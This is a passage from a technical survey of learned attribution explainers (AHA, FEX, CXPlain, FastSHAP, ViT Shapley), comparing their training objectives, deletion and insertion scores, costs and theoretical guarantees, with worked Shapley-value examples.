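| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |

TIS is a perturbation method that reruns the transformer on many subsets of its patches, and LeGrad is a fast gradient method. AHA runs in a single pass, about 70 times faster than TIS, and performs nearly as well. But TIS is well ahead on insertion, and its insertion score minus its deletion score is also higher, at 0.496 against 0.473. This is surprising because AHA is trained directly on both scores, while TIS optimises neither.

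AHA's small lead on deletion also depends on the fill. With a black fill, AHA scored 0.120 and TIS 0.121, and with the mean colour both scored 0.133. Most of the lead comes from the blurred fill, where AHA scored 0.162 and TIS 0.173.

With other classifiers, AHA again did better on deletion than on insertion relative to competing methods. For ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, AHA scored 0.147 on deletion and 0.565 on insertion, while TIS scored 0.170 and 0.609. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.174 against 0.275, but Grad-CAM had the better insertion score, 0.627 against 0.591.

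Changing the test can reverse the order of the methods. TIS was ahead of MDA on the full validation set, but on MDA's own test MDA had the higher insertion score, 0.856 against 0.761. That test uses 5,000 photographs that the model classifies with high confidence, with a black fill for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion. AHA did best on MDA's test on both scores, with 0.147 for deletion and 0.862 for insertion.

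Schinagl and colleagues also multiplied each photograph by its attribution map, which darkened unimportant areas, and measured the average percentage drop in the model's confidence. The drop was 15.9% for AHA and 11.2% for TIS. Unlike deletion and insertion, this measure depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order, and AHA was not trained on it. AHA also scored best on the ROAD measure, which fills gaps less conspicuously, and second to MDA on the MAS measure, which accounts for attribution size.

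AHA was compared only with slower or simpler methods, not with another learned explainer. The results therefore don't show whether training on the deletion and insertion scores works better than training on a different objective, such as FastSHAP's.

### Refinement and cost

AHA can optionally refine its explanation of a single image. The explainer takes a few gradient steps on the test photograph, using the same loss without the random noise, and then outputs a new attribution map. Three steps improved deletion from 0.138 to 0.121 and insertion from 0.611 to 0.649, and further steps helped less. With three steps, AHA beat TIS on both scores in about half the time.

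Refinement optimises a close approximation of the test score on the same image being tested, so an attribution's score could improve because of some oddity in how the classifier responds to masked images. TIS still preserved confidence better on the darkened photographs, with a drop of 11.2% compared with 12.5% for the refined maps.

Refinement also gives up some of the speed that motivates amortization. A refined explanation takes about 34 times as long as a single pass and needs gradients through the target model. But it depends on fresh tests of the model on the image being explained, a safeguard that fully amortized explainers lack.

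Training takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate how many explanations AHA must produce before its total running time, including training, falls below that of a slower method:

| Slower method | Single pass | Three refinement steps |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | 1,190 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 14,070 | 26,130 |
| ViT-CX | 19,190 | 51,760 |

ViT-CX is another perturbation method for transformers. Training with 8 steps per curve instead of 16 cuts the training time to about 2 hours and more than halves these numbers, but slightly reduces quality.

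These figures count elapsed time and treat the four cards as one machine. If we count each card's time separately and assume the training and testing cards are equally fast, the break-even point with TIS rises to about 56,000 explanations for a single pass. There is no break-even point with Grad-CAM or LeGrad, because they are at least as fast and need no training, so any advantage over them has to come from better explanations.

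### An explainer that outlives its target model

The explainer has to be trained again whenever the target model changes. Schinagl and colleagues tested what happens without retraining. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for one pass over ImageNet, with a small white circle added to every training photograph of sunglasses. The fine-tuned classifier then recognised sunglasses in every test photograph of them that had a circle added. They chose sunglasses because the original classifier often got that class wrong, which made the circle's effect easy to see.

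They then used the AHA explainer trained on the old classifier to explain the new classifier's predictions. In a single pass, the explainer highlighted generic features of the class and missed the circle. When they refined it using the new classifier, the highlighted area moved towards the circle over five steps.

The single pass fails because the explainer takes only the photograph and the requested class as input, so replacing the classifier cannot change its output. Its map may well have been a good explanation of the old model, which had never learned to associate circles with sunglasses. Phang and colleagues' masking network takes the classifier's activations as input, so it would at least have produced a different mask, but it would not have been trained on the new activations.

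This makes an outdated explainer hard to notice. Its maps still look sensible, perhaps more so than correct ones, since sunglasses are a more plausible reason for the label than a white circle. Someone who used the explainer to monitor a classifier across updates would keep seeing the reasons that applied to the first version. The explainer's deletion score from training can't reveal the problem either, because it was measured on the old model.

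One simple check is to hide the highlighted region and rerun the current classifier. If the probability of "sunglasses" stays high with the glasses hidden and the circle visible, the explanation has missed something. This check takes only one or two extra runs of the classifier, much less computation than refinement. However, it shows only that the map is wrong, not what it should have highlighted.

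The results are encouraging for refinement, but they cover only one class and consist of example images, without a measured success rate. The circle was also an unusually strong and compact cue. Three to five gradient steps may not be enough to reveal a subtler change, such as a fine-tuned model relying somewhat less on an animal's face and more on its fur, or less on an object and more on its typical background.

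### What the frozen backbone may contribute

AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, while most methods for vision transformers produce coarse blocks the size of a patch. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that this precision lets a single pass compete with methods that optimise each image separately. But the precision may come partly from the explainer's own knowledge of images.

The explainer's encoder is DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images and kept frozen. Training adjusts only a decoder, which turns DINOv3's features into a map, and a vector for each class, which specifies what the decoder should locate. If the features already separate a dog from the grass behind it, the decoder can produce a dog-shaped map even if the target model did not use the whole dog. Dabkowski and Gal's pretrained encoder raised the same concern.

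The training signal also constrains fine detail fairly loosely. Each training step uses only the average attribution in squares at least 8 pixels wide, and the random shifts of the grid constrain an edge's exact position indirectly. A sharp outline around an ear could therefore reflect how DINOv3 represents ears more than how the classifier responds to those pixels.

Other evidence suggests that the backbone is not the only influence on the maps. On a set of photographs with human-drawn outlines, AHA's maps for ViT-B/32 scored 0.667 for overlap with the objects, against 0.586 for TIS. MDA, which has no pretrained explainer and works on whole patches, scored 0.702. Optimising the two scores can therefore produce object-shaped maps even without DINOv3. In a photograph that the classifier mistook for a can opener, AHA highlighted the bottle caps, a plausible cause of the mistake. The refined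 maps in the circle experiment also show that the decoder can highlight something other than the labelled object.

Schinagl and colleagues did not train AHA with a different backbone, which would be the most direct way to separate the backbone's influence from the classifier's. If an explainer with a weaker backbone produced blurrier maps but equally good deletion and insertion scores, the sharp outlines would come from DINOv3, and users could learn little about the classifier from them. AHA's explainers also transfer to related classifiers with only a modest loss in score, which could be because the classifiers rely on similar evidence or because the explainers draw on the same backbone knowledge.

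### Training without the target model's gradients

AHA needs gradients through the target model, which rules it out for a model that users can only query. Pan, Moniz and Chawla, in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, avoid this requirement with reinforcement learning. Their explainer, FEX, outputs a probability for each feature. During training, FEX draws random masks by keeping each feature with its probability, and the target model classifies each masked input. The reward for a mask m is

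$$c(m,x)=\frac{f(m\cdot x)}{K_m}$$

where f is the probability of the class and K_m is the number of features kept. A mask earns a high reward if the model remains confident when it sees only a few features.

A second network predicts the average reward for each input. Training makes a mask more likely if its reward is above this average and less likely if it is below. This calculation uses only the target model's output. The drawback is a less informative signal, since the reward applies to the whole mask and does not show which features were responsible for it. But FEX's masks are always 0 or 1, so the target model never classifies the half-faded regions that AHA's soft masks can produce.

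Pan and colleagues add three further components. Proximal policy optimization limits how much the probabilities can change in one update. A small bonus for randomness keeps FEX trying new masks. A penalty applies if the average attributions for the classes do not match the target model's predicted probabilities for them. Without this penalty, FEX could not distinguish a golden retriever from a Siamese cat in a photograph of both.

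The reward strongly favours small masks. On an image of 196 patches, the reward is 0.05 for one patch that gives the correct class a probability of 5%, but only 0.045 for twenty patches that give that class a probability of 90%. In the film review, the reward is 0.8 for either adjective alone and 0.4 for the two together.

This creates a mismatch between the attribution FEX is meant to compute and the one its training favours. Pan and colleagues weight every possible mask by its reward and define a feature's ideal attribution as the share of the total weight that belongs to masks that keep it. For the review, that gives 0.58 for each adjective and 0.43 for the exclamation mark. But training maximises the average reward, which is highest when FEX always draws the best mask. In the limit, training would give one adjective a probability of 1 and the other 0. The bonus for randomness works against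 this, but its weight is only 0.00001.

Training FEX on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs took about 5 hours on one graphics card. Pan and colleagues then tested it on 5,000 validation photographs, tracking a vision transformer's accuracy as they hid patches in order of attribution. The area under the accuracy curve should be low when they hide the most important patches first and high when they hide the least important first.

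| Method | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 |
| Random order | 0.635 | 0.579 |

The full version of FEX did best on both measures. AttLRP, which uses attention weights and other signals inside the transformer, came closest when the most important patches were removed first. But when FEX and FastSHAP were trained on the same 50,000 images, FEX did better on one measure and worse on the other. Pan and colleagues did not train FastSHAP on the full set because it was too slow. FEX is therefore more practical in their setting, but it is unclear which method would be more accurate with equal data. Pan and colleagues also gave RISE 100 masks per image, far fewer than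 the thousands that Petsiuk and colleagues used.

The penalty on class averages accounts for much of FEX's performance. Without it, the deletion and insertion scores worsened to 0.390 and 0.662. Replacing the explainer's transformer with a U-Net had a smaller effect, giving 0.335 and 0.713. On film reviews, FEX also outperformed RISE, Grad-CAM and AttLRP at choosing which words to restore first. Explaining 1,000 photographs took 7 seconds with FEX, 12 with FastSHAP and 260 with RISE.

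Schinagl and colleagues report both areas for AHA, 0.171 and 0.695, but these can't be compared directly with FEX's because Grad-CAM, which appears in both papers, scores 0.335 and 0.579 in one and 0.554 and 0.555 in the other. On the first measure, Grad-CAM's two scores differ by more than AHA's and FEX's do. Differences in the fill value, the photographs and the exact target model could all contribute to the discrepancy between the papers.

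## How does CXPlain learn from removing one feature at a time?

Unlike Dabkowski and Gal's network, AHA and FEX, *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses regression. It hides each feature of every training input once, measures how much worse the target model does without it, and trains a network to predict these measurements. The network never selects a mask during training, so it can't lower its loss by finding masks that disrupt the target model. But it can only be as good as the measurements, which miss a lot because they hide one feature at a time.

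### From removals to a training target

Let X be an input with p features, y its correct label, f the target model and L the loss function that scores the model's predictions. Schwab and Karlen compute the target for each training input in four steps:

1. Run the target model on the complete input and record its loss, ε(X) = L(y, f(X)).
2. Hide feature i, leave everything else in place, and record the new loss, ε(X∖i).
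3. Subtract the first loss from the second to get the increase, Δᵢ = ε(X∖i) − ε(X).
4. Repeat for every feature and divide each increase by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1:

$$\omega_i(X)=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_{j}\Delta_j}$$

The explainer network then takes X and outputs its own scores âᵢ, which are positive and also add up to 1. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of scores over the N training inputs:

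$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X}\sum_{i}\omega_i(X)\,\ln\frac{\omega_i(X)}{\hat a_i(X)}$$

For each input, the inner sum is zero when the explainer's scores match the targets, and it grows when the explainer gives too low a score to a feature with a high target.

For example, a model might give a film review a score of 1, with 0.8 coming from the word "superb" and 0.2 from an exclamation mark. If the loss is 1 minus the score, it starts at 0. Deleting "superb" raises the loss to 0.8 and deleting the exclamation mark raises it to 0.2, so those are the two features' targets.

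The procedure uses only the target model's outputs, so it works for models without gradients. The *CXPlain* software lets users choose the target model, the explainer's architecture, the loss and the method of hiding features. When images are cut into 196 regions, each training image takes 197 runs of the target model, about a twelfth as many as KernelSHAP uses by default.

Those 197 runs are also enough to compute the scores directly for a new image with a known label, without an explainer. Schwab and Karlen recommend this direct method when labels are available, for instance while developing a model. The explainer network is useful when labels are missing or speed matters. Ignoring the time to train it, the network saves computation over direct removal only after it has explained more images than it was trained on. Compared with a method that uses 10,000 runs per image, as LIME and SHAP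 did in Schwab and Karlen's experiments, it breaks even after explaining one new image for every 51 training images.

### What the label and the fill leave out

Because the loss compares the prediction with the correct label, CXPlain measures how much a feature helps the model be right, which can differ from how much the feature drives the prediction. Suppose a sarcastic review is labelled negative, but the word "superb" leads the model to call it positive. Deleting the word lowers the loss, so the increase in loss is negative even though the word caused the mistake. The formula guarantees scores between 0 and 1 only when no increase is negative.

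A reviewer of the paper for the NeurIPS 2019 conference raised a related problem. If hiding some pixels changes the prediction from one wrong class to another but leaves the loss the same, CXPlain gives those pixels no credit, though someone debugging the classifier would want to know about them.

The scores also depend on the value that replaces a removed feature. Schwab and Karlen suggest using zero, if it has no special meaning in the data, or the feature's mean over the data set. For text, they delete the word. When handwritten digits are white on black, zero is the background colour, so hiding an empty region changes nothing and the region scores zero. This happens even to the empty left side of a 3, which helps distinguish it from an 8.

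Any fill can also change the output just by making the input unusual, as *DocXEval* (2026) cautions. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the fixed fills that removed the most information also produced the most unusual inputs. This problem affects CXPlain's targets less than many others, because each masked image differs from the original in only one region.

### What "causal" means here

Schwab and Karlen call their objective causal in the sense defined by the economist Clive Granger. By his definition, x causes y if we can predict y better with all the available information than with all of it except x. The definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before effects. We usually can't confirm either assumption from observational data, but both hold for a deterministic target model, which computes its output only from the input features.

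In this sense of the word, a feature can cause a prediction without causing the predicted event. If a model predicts rain from the number of open umbrellas, hiding that number raises the model's loss, so CXPlain rates it as a cause of the prediction, even though umbrellas don't cause rain. Schwab and Karlen state this limit. They also explained in their response to the reviewers that they don't aim to estimate what would happen if a feature took a different value. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) treats questions about setting a variable to a new value as the central case of causal reasoning, so readers who know that literature can easily misread the label.

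The objective first appeared in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* by Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), where a single network learned to make predictions and attributions together. To measure the loss without a feature, that network included a separate small predictor trained on the remaining features. CXPlain instead reruns the finished target model with the feature hidden. This works with any model but departs from Granger's definition, which is based on how well we could predict without the feature. A predictor trained without a feature can learn to rely on the others, while a finished model may do badly only because it wasn't trained with features hidden.

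### Redundant features

The original three-feature review, with both "superb" and "wonderful", shows what single removals miss. The loss is again 1 − v.

| Feature hidden | v | Loss | Increase | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| 1 ("superb") | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2 ("wonderful") | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 (exclamation mark) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Hiding either adjective alone doesn't change the output because the other is still there. The exclamation mark therefore receives all the importance, even though the adjectives account for 0.8 of the output. Shapley values would give 0.4 to each adjective and 0.2 to the exclamation mark.

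The three increases add up to 0.2, but hiding all three features lowers the output by 1.0, so single removals account for only a fifth of the prediction. Normalising the increases by dividing each by their sum hides this shortfall. If the review had no exclamation mark, every increase would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

More training doesn't fix the problem, because the error is in the target. For this review, the training loss is −ln â₃, which is 1.61 for an explainer that outputs the Shapley values, 1.10 for one that scores all three features equally, and zero for one that gives all the credit to the exclamation mark. An undertrained explainer could give more accurate scores than a well-trained one. If it had learned from other reviews that "superb" usually matters, but had not yet learned to check for a second adjective, it would give "superb" some credit here.

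The resulting ranking, with the exclamation mark first, is also the one that did worst under AHA's loss.

Features that work only together have the opposite problem. If the score of 0.8 required both adjectives, hiding either one would lower the score by 0.8, and the increases in error would be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Both adjectives would then get 0.44 and the exclamation mark 0.11. Schwab and colleagues correctly note that their definition credits such features equally, but it counts the same 0.8 twice and so understates the exclamation mark's importance.

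Removing one feature measures what it adds when all the others are present. If the features contribute additively, each adds the same amount whatever else is present, so one removal is enough. Otherwise, a single removal can mislead. *Explaining by Removing* warns that correlated features can each score near zero even when the group matters a great deal. Another NeurIPS reviewer called the one-by-one approach an "extreme approximation" for deep networks, but accepted that it saves computation.

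### What grouping repairs

A single pixel in an image rarely gives a classifier information that its neighbours don't, so Schwab and Karlen recommend hiding blocks of adjacent pixels, which also reduces the number of runs. In the film review, treating the two adjectives as one feature solves the same problem. Hiding both raises the loss by 0.8 and hiding the exclamation mark raises it by 0.2, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

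Grouping works only if the redundant features are in the same group. Grouping "superb" with the exclamation mark would give that pair a score of 1 and "wonderful" a score of 0. Blocks of neighbouring pixels handle redundancy within a small area, but not between distant parts of an image. In a photograph of two dogs, hiding a block over one dog may leave the prediction unchanged because the other dog is still visible. Larger blocks don't help unless one covers both dogs, and they make the attribution coarser.

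Removing pairs of regions as well would catch some of these cases, but 196 regions form 19,110 pairs, and this would still miss evidence that appears three times. Grouping is most useful when someone already knows which features carry the same information, such as several table columns that record the same measurement in different units.

### Uncertainty intervals

Schwab and Karlen also wanted to warn users when an attribution is unreliable, so they used the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data collected. They drew N inputs at random with replacement from the N training inputs, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and trained an explainer on this sample. They repeated this M times and took the median of the M explainers' scores as each feature's attribution. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of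 these scores, and a wide interval means the attribution is uncertain.

To test the intervals, they ranked the pixels in 100 images of handwritten digits by the measured effect of hiding each pixel, and compared this with the explainer's ranking. They then checked whether, among the 2.5% of pixels with the largest measured effects, those with the widest intervals were also the most badly misranked. Interval width correlated with the ranking error significantly better than random guesses did, even with five explainers, and the correlation improved as the number of explainers rose to 100. One of these explainers took 289 seconds to train, so training 100 would take about eight hours.

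The intervals show how much the scores vary with the choice of training inputs. They don't reflect the effects of the fill value or redundancy, because all the explainers learn from targets computed in the same way. For the review with two adjectives, every explainer learns from the target (0, 0, 1), so they could all give nearly the same wrong scores. The test couldn't detect this because it treated the results of single removals as correct.

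### The experiments and a later re-test

The main experiments, from 2019, used two small image tasks, each with 100 test images:

| | Handwritten digits | Animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 8 or 3 | gorilla or zebra |
| Target model's accuracy | 99.85% | 96.73% |
| Size of each region | 2 × 2 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Share of pixels hidden in the test | 10% | 30% |
| Time to train the explainer | 499 seconds | 372 seconds |

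The training times are for a U-Net and exclude the time to compute the targets. Schwab and Karlen hid the pixels that each method rated most important and measured how much the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the original class fell. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 4.6.

On the digits, CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, the best competing method, which works only for neural networks. On the photographs, it did significantly better than LIME, the strongest competitor there (p < 0.01). It was significantly faster than LIME and SHAP on both tasks, and about as fast as gradient methods. The U-Net did significantly better on the digits than a plain network without convolutional layers. In a third experiment, CXPlain explained a random forest that classified Twitter messages as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. It gave high scores to emotional words, but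 Schwab and Karlen only inspected examples and did not measure fidelity.

One reviewer suspected that the test favoured CXPlain because the test resembles CXPlain's training objective more than those of its competitors. Both do measure the damage from hiding pixels, but the test hides many regions together, while the training targets come from hiding one at a time. CXPlain's good results therefore suggest that removing one region at a time ranked the regions of these images reasonably well. The test covered only two classes and 100 images per task, which is a narrow basis for expecting the same elsewhere. The NeurIPS meta-review called the paper a solid and well-supported addition to the literature.

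Jethani and colleagues later trained CXPlain on two image collections with ten classes each. Training took 93 minutes on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and 538 minutes on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images. Once trained, CXPlain produced 1,000 explanations in about 2.4 seconds. It only occasionally highlighted the important regions in the examples they inspected, and it scored lower than FastSHAP when they compared the two using an evaluator model. Both explainers used the same network architecture, so the difference in training probably explains the gap. FastSHAP trains by hiding many regions at once and gets its values from a surrogate model that has learned to handle masked images.

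## How does FastSHAP learn Shapley values without being shown any?

CXPlain assigned all the credit for the film review to the exclamation mark because it never hid both adjectives at once. Shapley values avoid this problem by accounting for every subset of features, but images have too many subsets for computing a training set of exact values to be practical. FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, trains a network to predict Shapley values without such a training set. It relies on a game theory result, published by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, that the Shapley values are also the solution to a least-squares problem. The squared error in that problem can serve as the network's loss.

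### Shapley values as a best fit

Suppose we approximate v with an additive model. Each feature i gets a fixed number φᵢ, and the predicted value of a subset is v(∅) plus the numbers of the features in it. Unless v really is additive, no choice of numbers gets every subset right, so we look for the best compromise:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\neq N}w(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

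The condition on the right is called the efficiency constraint. The weights w(S) are called the Shapley kernel:

$$w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The sum leaves out the empty set and the full set, where this formula would divide by zero. The constraint already makes the additive model exact for both.

To see why the solution is the Shapley values, set the derivative for each feature to zero and subtract the equation for feature j from the equation for feature i. Most terms cancel, leaving

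$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\big(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\big)$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The least-squares fit therefore gives the correct differences between the features' values, and the constraint gives the correct total. The differences and the total together determine every value.

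For the review with "superb" (feature 1), "wonderful" (feature 2) and an exclamation mark (feature 3), the kernel gives all six proper subsets the same weight of 1/3. The difference formula gives φ₁ − φ₃ = ½(0.8 − 0.2) + ½(0.8 − 1.0) = 0.2. The two adjectives are interchangeable, so φ₁ = φ₂. Since the three values must also add up to 1, the solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

| Features known (S) | v(S) | Sum of the Shapley values in S | Squared error |
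|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2, 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

The average squared error is 0.64/6, or about 0.107. The exact Shapley values don't bring it to zero because either adjective alone is worth 0.8 and both together are also worth 0.8, which no additive model can reproduce.

With more features, the kernel gives very small and very large subsets the highest probability. For 196 patches, a draw from the kernel is about 49 times as likely to show a single patch as exactly half of them.

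### The training procedure

KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input, using a sample of subsets. FastSHAP replaces the numbers φᵢ with the output of a network and averages the squared error over many inputs x and classes y:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and φ̂ for its output. The probability of drawing S is proportional to w(S). Each training step works as follows:

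1. Draw an input, a class and a subset S.
2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get an attribution.
3. Adjust the attribution so that it satisfies the efficiency constraint.
4. Look up v(S) and compute the squared error for this one subset.
5. Change the explainer's weights slightly to reduce the error.

The gradient passes only through the explainer, so v can come from any model that returns an output, including a decision tree. The explainer also doesn't affect which subset is sampled, so, as with CXPlain, it can't lower its loss by finding masks that disrupt the target model.

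One subset gives one equation for d unknowns, so a single training step provides very little information about that input's Shapley values. Over many steps, the gradient updates on average move the network's estimates towards the Shapley values. Because the same network handles all inputs, what it learns from one review carries over to similar ones.

Estimating the loss from single random subsets makes the gradients noisy. Jethani and colleagues reduce the noise by using batches of inputs, computing the loss for all classes at once, and drawing several subsets for each input (32 to 64 in their experiments on tabular data). They also use paired sampling, which pairs each subset with its complement, the features it leaves out. In the review example, {1} would be paired with {2, 3}, so every pair includes each feature exactly once. Pairing improved accuracy on all four tabular data sets they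 tried, whenever they drew more than one subset per input.

### The efficiency constraint

Step 3 spreads any error in the total evenly over the features:

$$\hat\phi_i\ \leftarrow\ \hat\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Big(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Big)$$

If the explainer outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) for the review, the total is 0.1 too low, so each value rises by 0.033. Jethani and colleagues prove that this normalisation never moves an attribution further from the Shapley values. Attributions with the right total form a plane that contains the Shapley values, and normalisation moves the explainer's output to the nearest point on that plane.

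Without the constraint, minimizing the loss no longer gives the Shapley values. For the review, the best unconstrained fit is (0.56, 0.56, 0.36), which adds up to 1.48. Raising every value above its Shapley value reduces the errors on the four subsets that the Shapley values underestimate, and the loss falls from 0.107 to 0.043.

Subtracting 0.16 from each value turns this fit back into the exact Shapley values. For any v, the unconstrained optimum is off by the same amount for every feature, because the kernel depends only on the size of a subset. The ranking is therefore right, but the sizes are wrong. Jethani and colleagues did not normalise in the FastSHAP paper's image experiments, so even a perfectly trained explainer would have learned the right order of the patches but shifted scores.

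Normalising during training as well as afterwards helps in practice. On a census data set, the average distance to the converged Shapley values was 0.023 with normalisation throughout, 0.041 with normalisation only after training and 0.050 with none. Jethani and colleagues also tried penalising the error in the total, which generally made the estimates worse.

### What the optimum guarantees

The average loss over all inputs is lowest when the loss for each input is as low as possible. For each input, only the Shapley values minimize the loss under the constraint. An explainer at the global optimum therefore outputs exact Shapley values for essentially every input the data distribution can produce.

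Reaching the optimum requires unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a network flexible enough to represent the solution. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so it can approximate the Shapley values if they change continuously with the input, as they do when v comes from an ordinary neural network. No real explainer meets all these conditions, and the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the training distribution.

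The loss alone doesn't show how close a real explainer's scores are to the Shapley values. An explainer that gave all three features of the review a score of 1/3 would have a loss of 0.116, close to the minimum of 0.107. If v were additive, the minimum would be zero and a loss of 0.116 would be a poor result.

The accuracy depends on how far the loss is above its minimum. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, proved that for a normalised explainer

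$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

where the left side is the average distance from the true Shapley values, L* is the loss that those values would have, and H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For the review, H is 1.5. The equal scores exceed the minimum loss by 0.0089, so the right side is √(3 × 0.0089), or 0.163. That is also the actual distance between (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), because the two sides are always equal when there is only one input.

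For a real target model, though, no one knows L*, since computing it would require the exact Shapley values. A falling loss therefore shows that the explainer is improving but not how much error remains. To measure the remaining error, researchers have to run a slow estimator on some test inputs until it converges and compare its results with the explainer's.

### The surrogate model

FastSHAP accepts any value function. By default, Jethani and colleagues use the conditional value. Averaging over plausible fills directly would take many runs for each subset, so they train a surrogate model g to predict the average in one run. The surrogate sees inputs in which a special value, one that never occurs in the data, marks the hidden features. Its training minimises

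$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,g(x_S)\big)\big]$$

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure of mismatch in CXPlain's loss) between the target model's probabilities on the complete input and the surrogate's on the masked input.

Suppose the target model gives a positive score of 0.9 to half the reviews containing "superb" and 0.3 to the other half. If the surrogate's only input is "superb", nothing in that input distinguishes the two groups, so the surrogate minimizes its loss by predicting the average, 0.6, which is the conditional value.

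When Shapley values are computed with a surrogate, a feature can get credit for the information it carries about the output, even if the target model doesn't use that feature. Suppose column B of a table is a copy of column A and the target model uses only A. The surrogate can predict the output equally well from either column, so the Shapley values split the credit between them, although changing B would never change the model's output. Jethani and colleagues describe this as showing the model's dependence on the information in a feature instead of its algebraic dependence. This is reasonable for finding out what evidence supports a prediction, but misleading for checking whether a lending model uses a protected attribute.

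The surrogate can also be wrong, and its errors pass into v. FastSHAP's attributions add up to the change in the surrogate's output, which only approximates the target model's. The main accuracy tests cannot detect these errors because their reference values come from the same surrogate.

### Accuracy on tables and speed on images

Jethani and colleagues tested accuracy on four tabular data sets with 12 to 96 features: census records, a bank's marketing campaign, company bankruptcies and online news articles. They ran KernelSHAP to convergence to get reference values, then counted how many model evaluations each sampling method needed per explanation to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. The table gives the ranges for the census, bankruptcy and news data.

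| Method | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with paired orders | 200–500 |

Permutation sampling adds features in random orders and averages their contributions. Much of KernelSHAP's apparent disadvantage comes from comparing FastSHAP with the plainest version of KernelSHAP, which needs several times more evaluations than versions with better sampling. FastSHAP still saves at least 200 evaluations per explanation, and on the marketing data it kept this advantage with two other value functions.

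These results show that a small network, with two or three layers of 128 units, can learn the Shapley values of a given v quite accurately. They don't show how accurate FastSHAP is on images. Jethani and colleagues considered reference values infeasible to compute for images, so they compared how well the methods ranked image regions instead.

They did measure running times on images, in minutes on one graphics card:

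| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, training | 694 | 146 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, training its surrogate | 362 | 73 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 460 | 586 |
| Grad-CAM, 1,000 explanations | 0.38 | 0.30 |

FastSHAP explains 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. Both methods need a surrogate here, so the only extra training time for FastSHAP is for the explainer. At these rates, FastSHAP recovers that time after explaining about 125 images on Imagenette and 720 on CIFAR-10.

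### Shapley values for vision transformers

Covert, Kim and Lee's method, ViT Shapley, adapts FastSHAP to vision transformers and removes the need for a fill value such as a black square or a blur. A transformer treats each image patch as a token, and its attention layers pass information between tokens in proportion to a set of weights. To hide a patch, ViT Shapley gives it a large negative attention score, which makes its weight practically zero, so the remaining patches receive no information from it.

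A transformer trained on complete images has not been trained to handle inputs with half the tokens missing. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy as the surrogate, drawing the number of visible patches at random and then choosing which patches to show. The explainer is also a vision transformer, initialized from an already trained one, which they found important because transformers are hard to train from scratch. It estimates the Shapley values for all classes in a single pass.

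These values are hard to check. In the 2022 paper, KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples per prediction to converge on vision transformers, about 40 times its default. Any accuracy test that used the default setting as its reference would mostly measure KernelSHAP's own noise.

### Learning from noisy estimates

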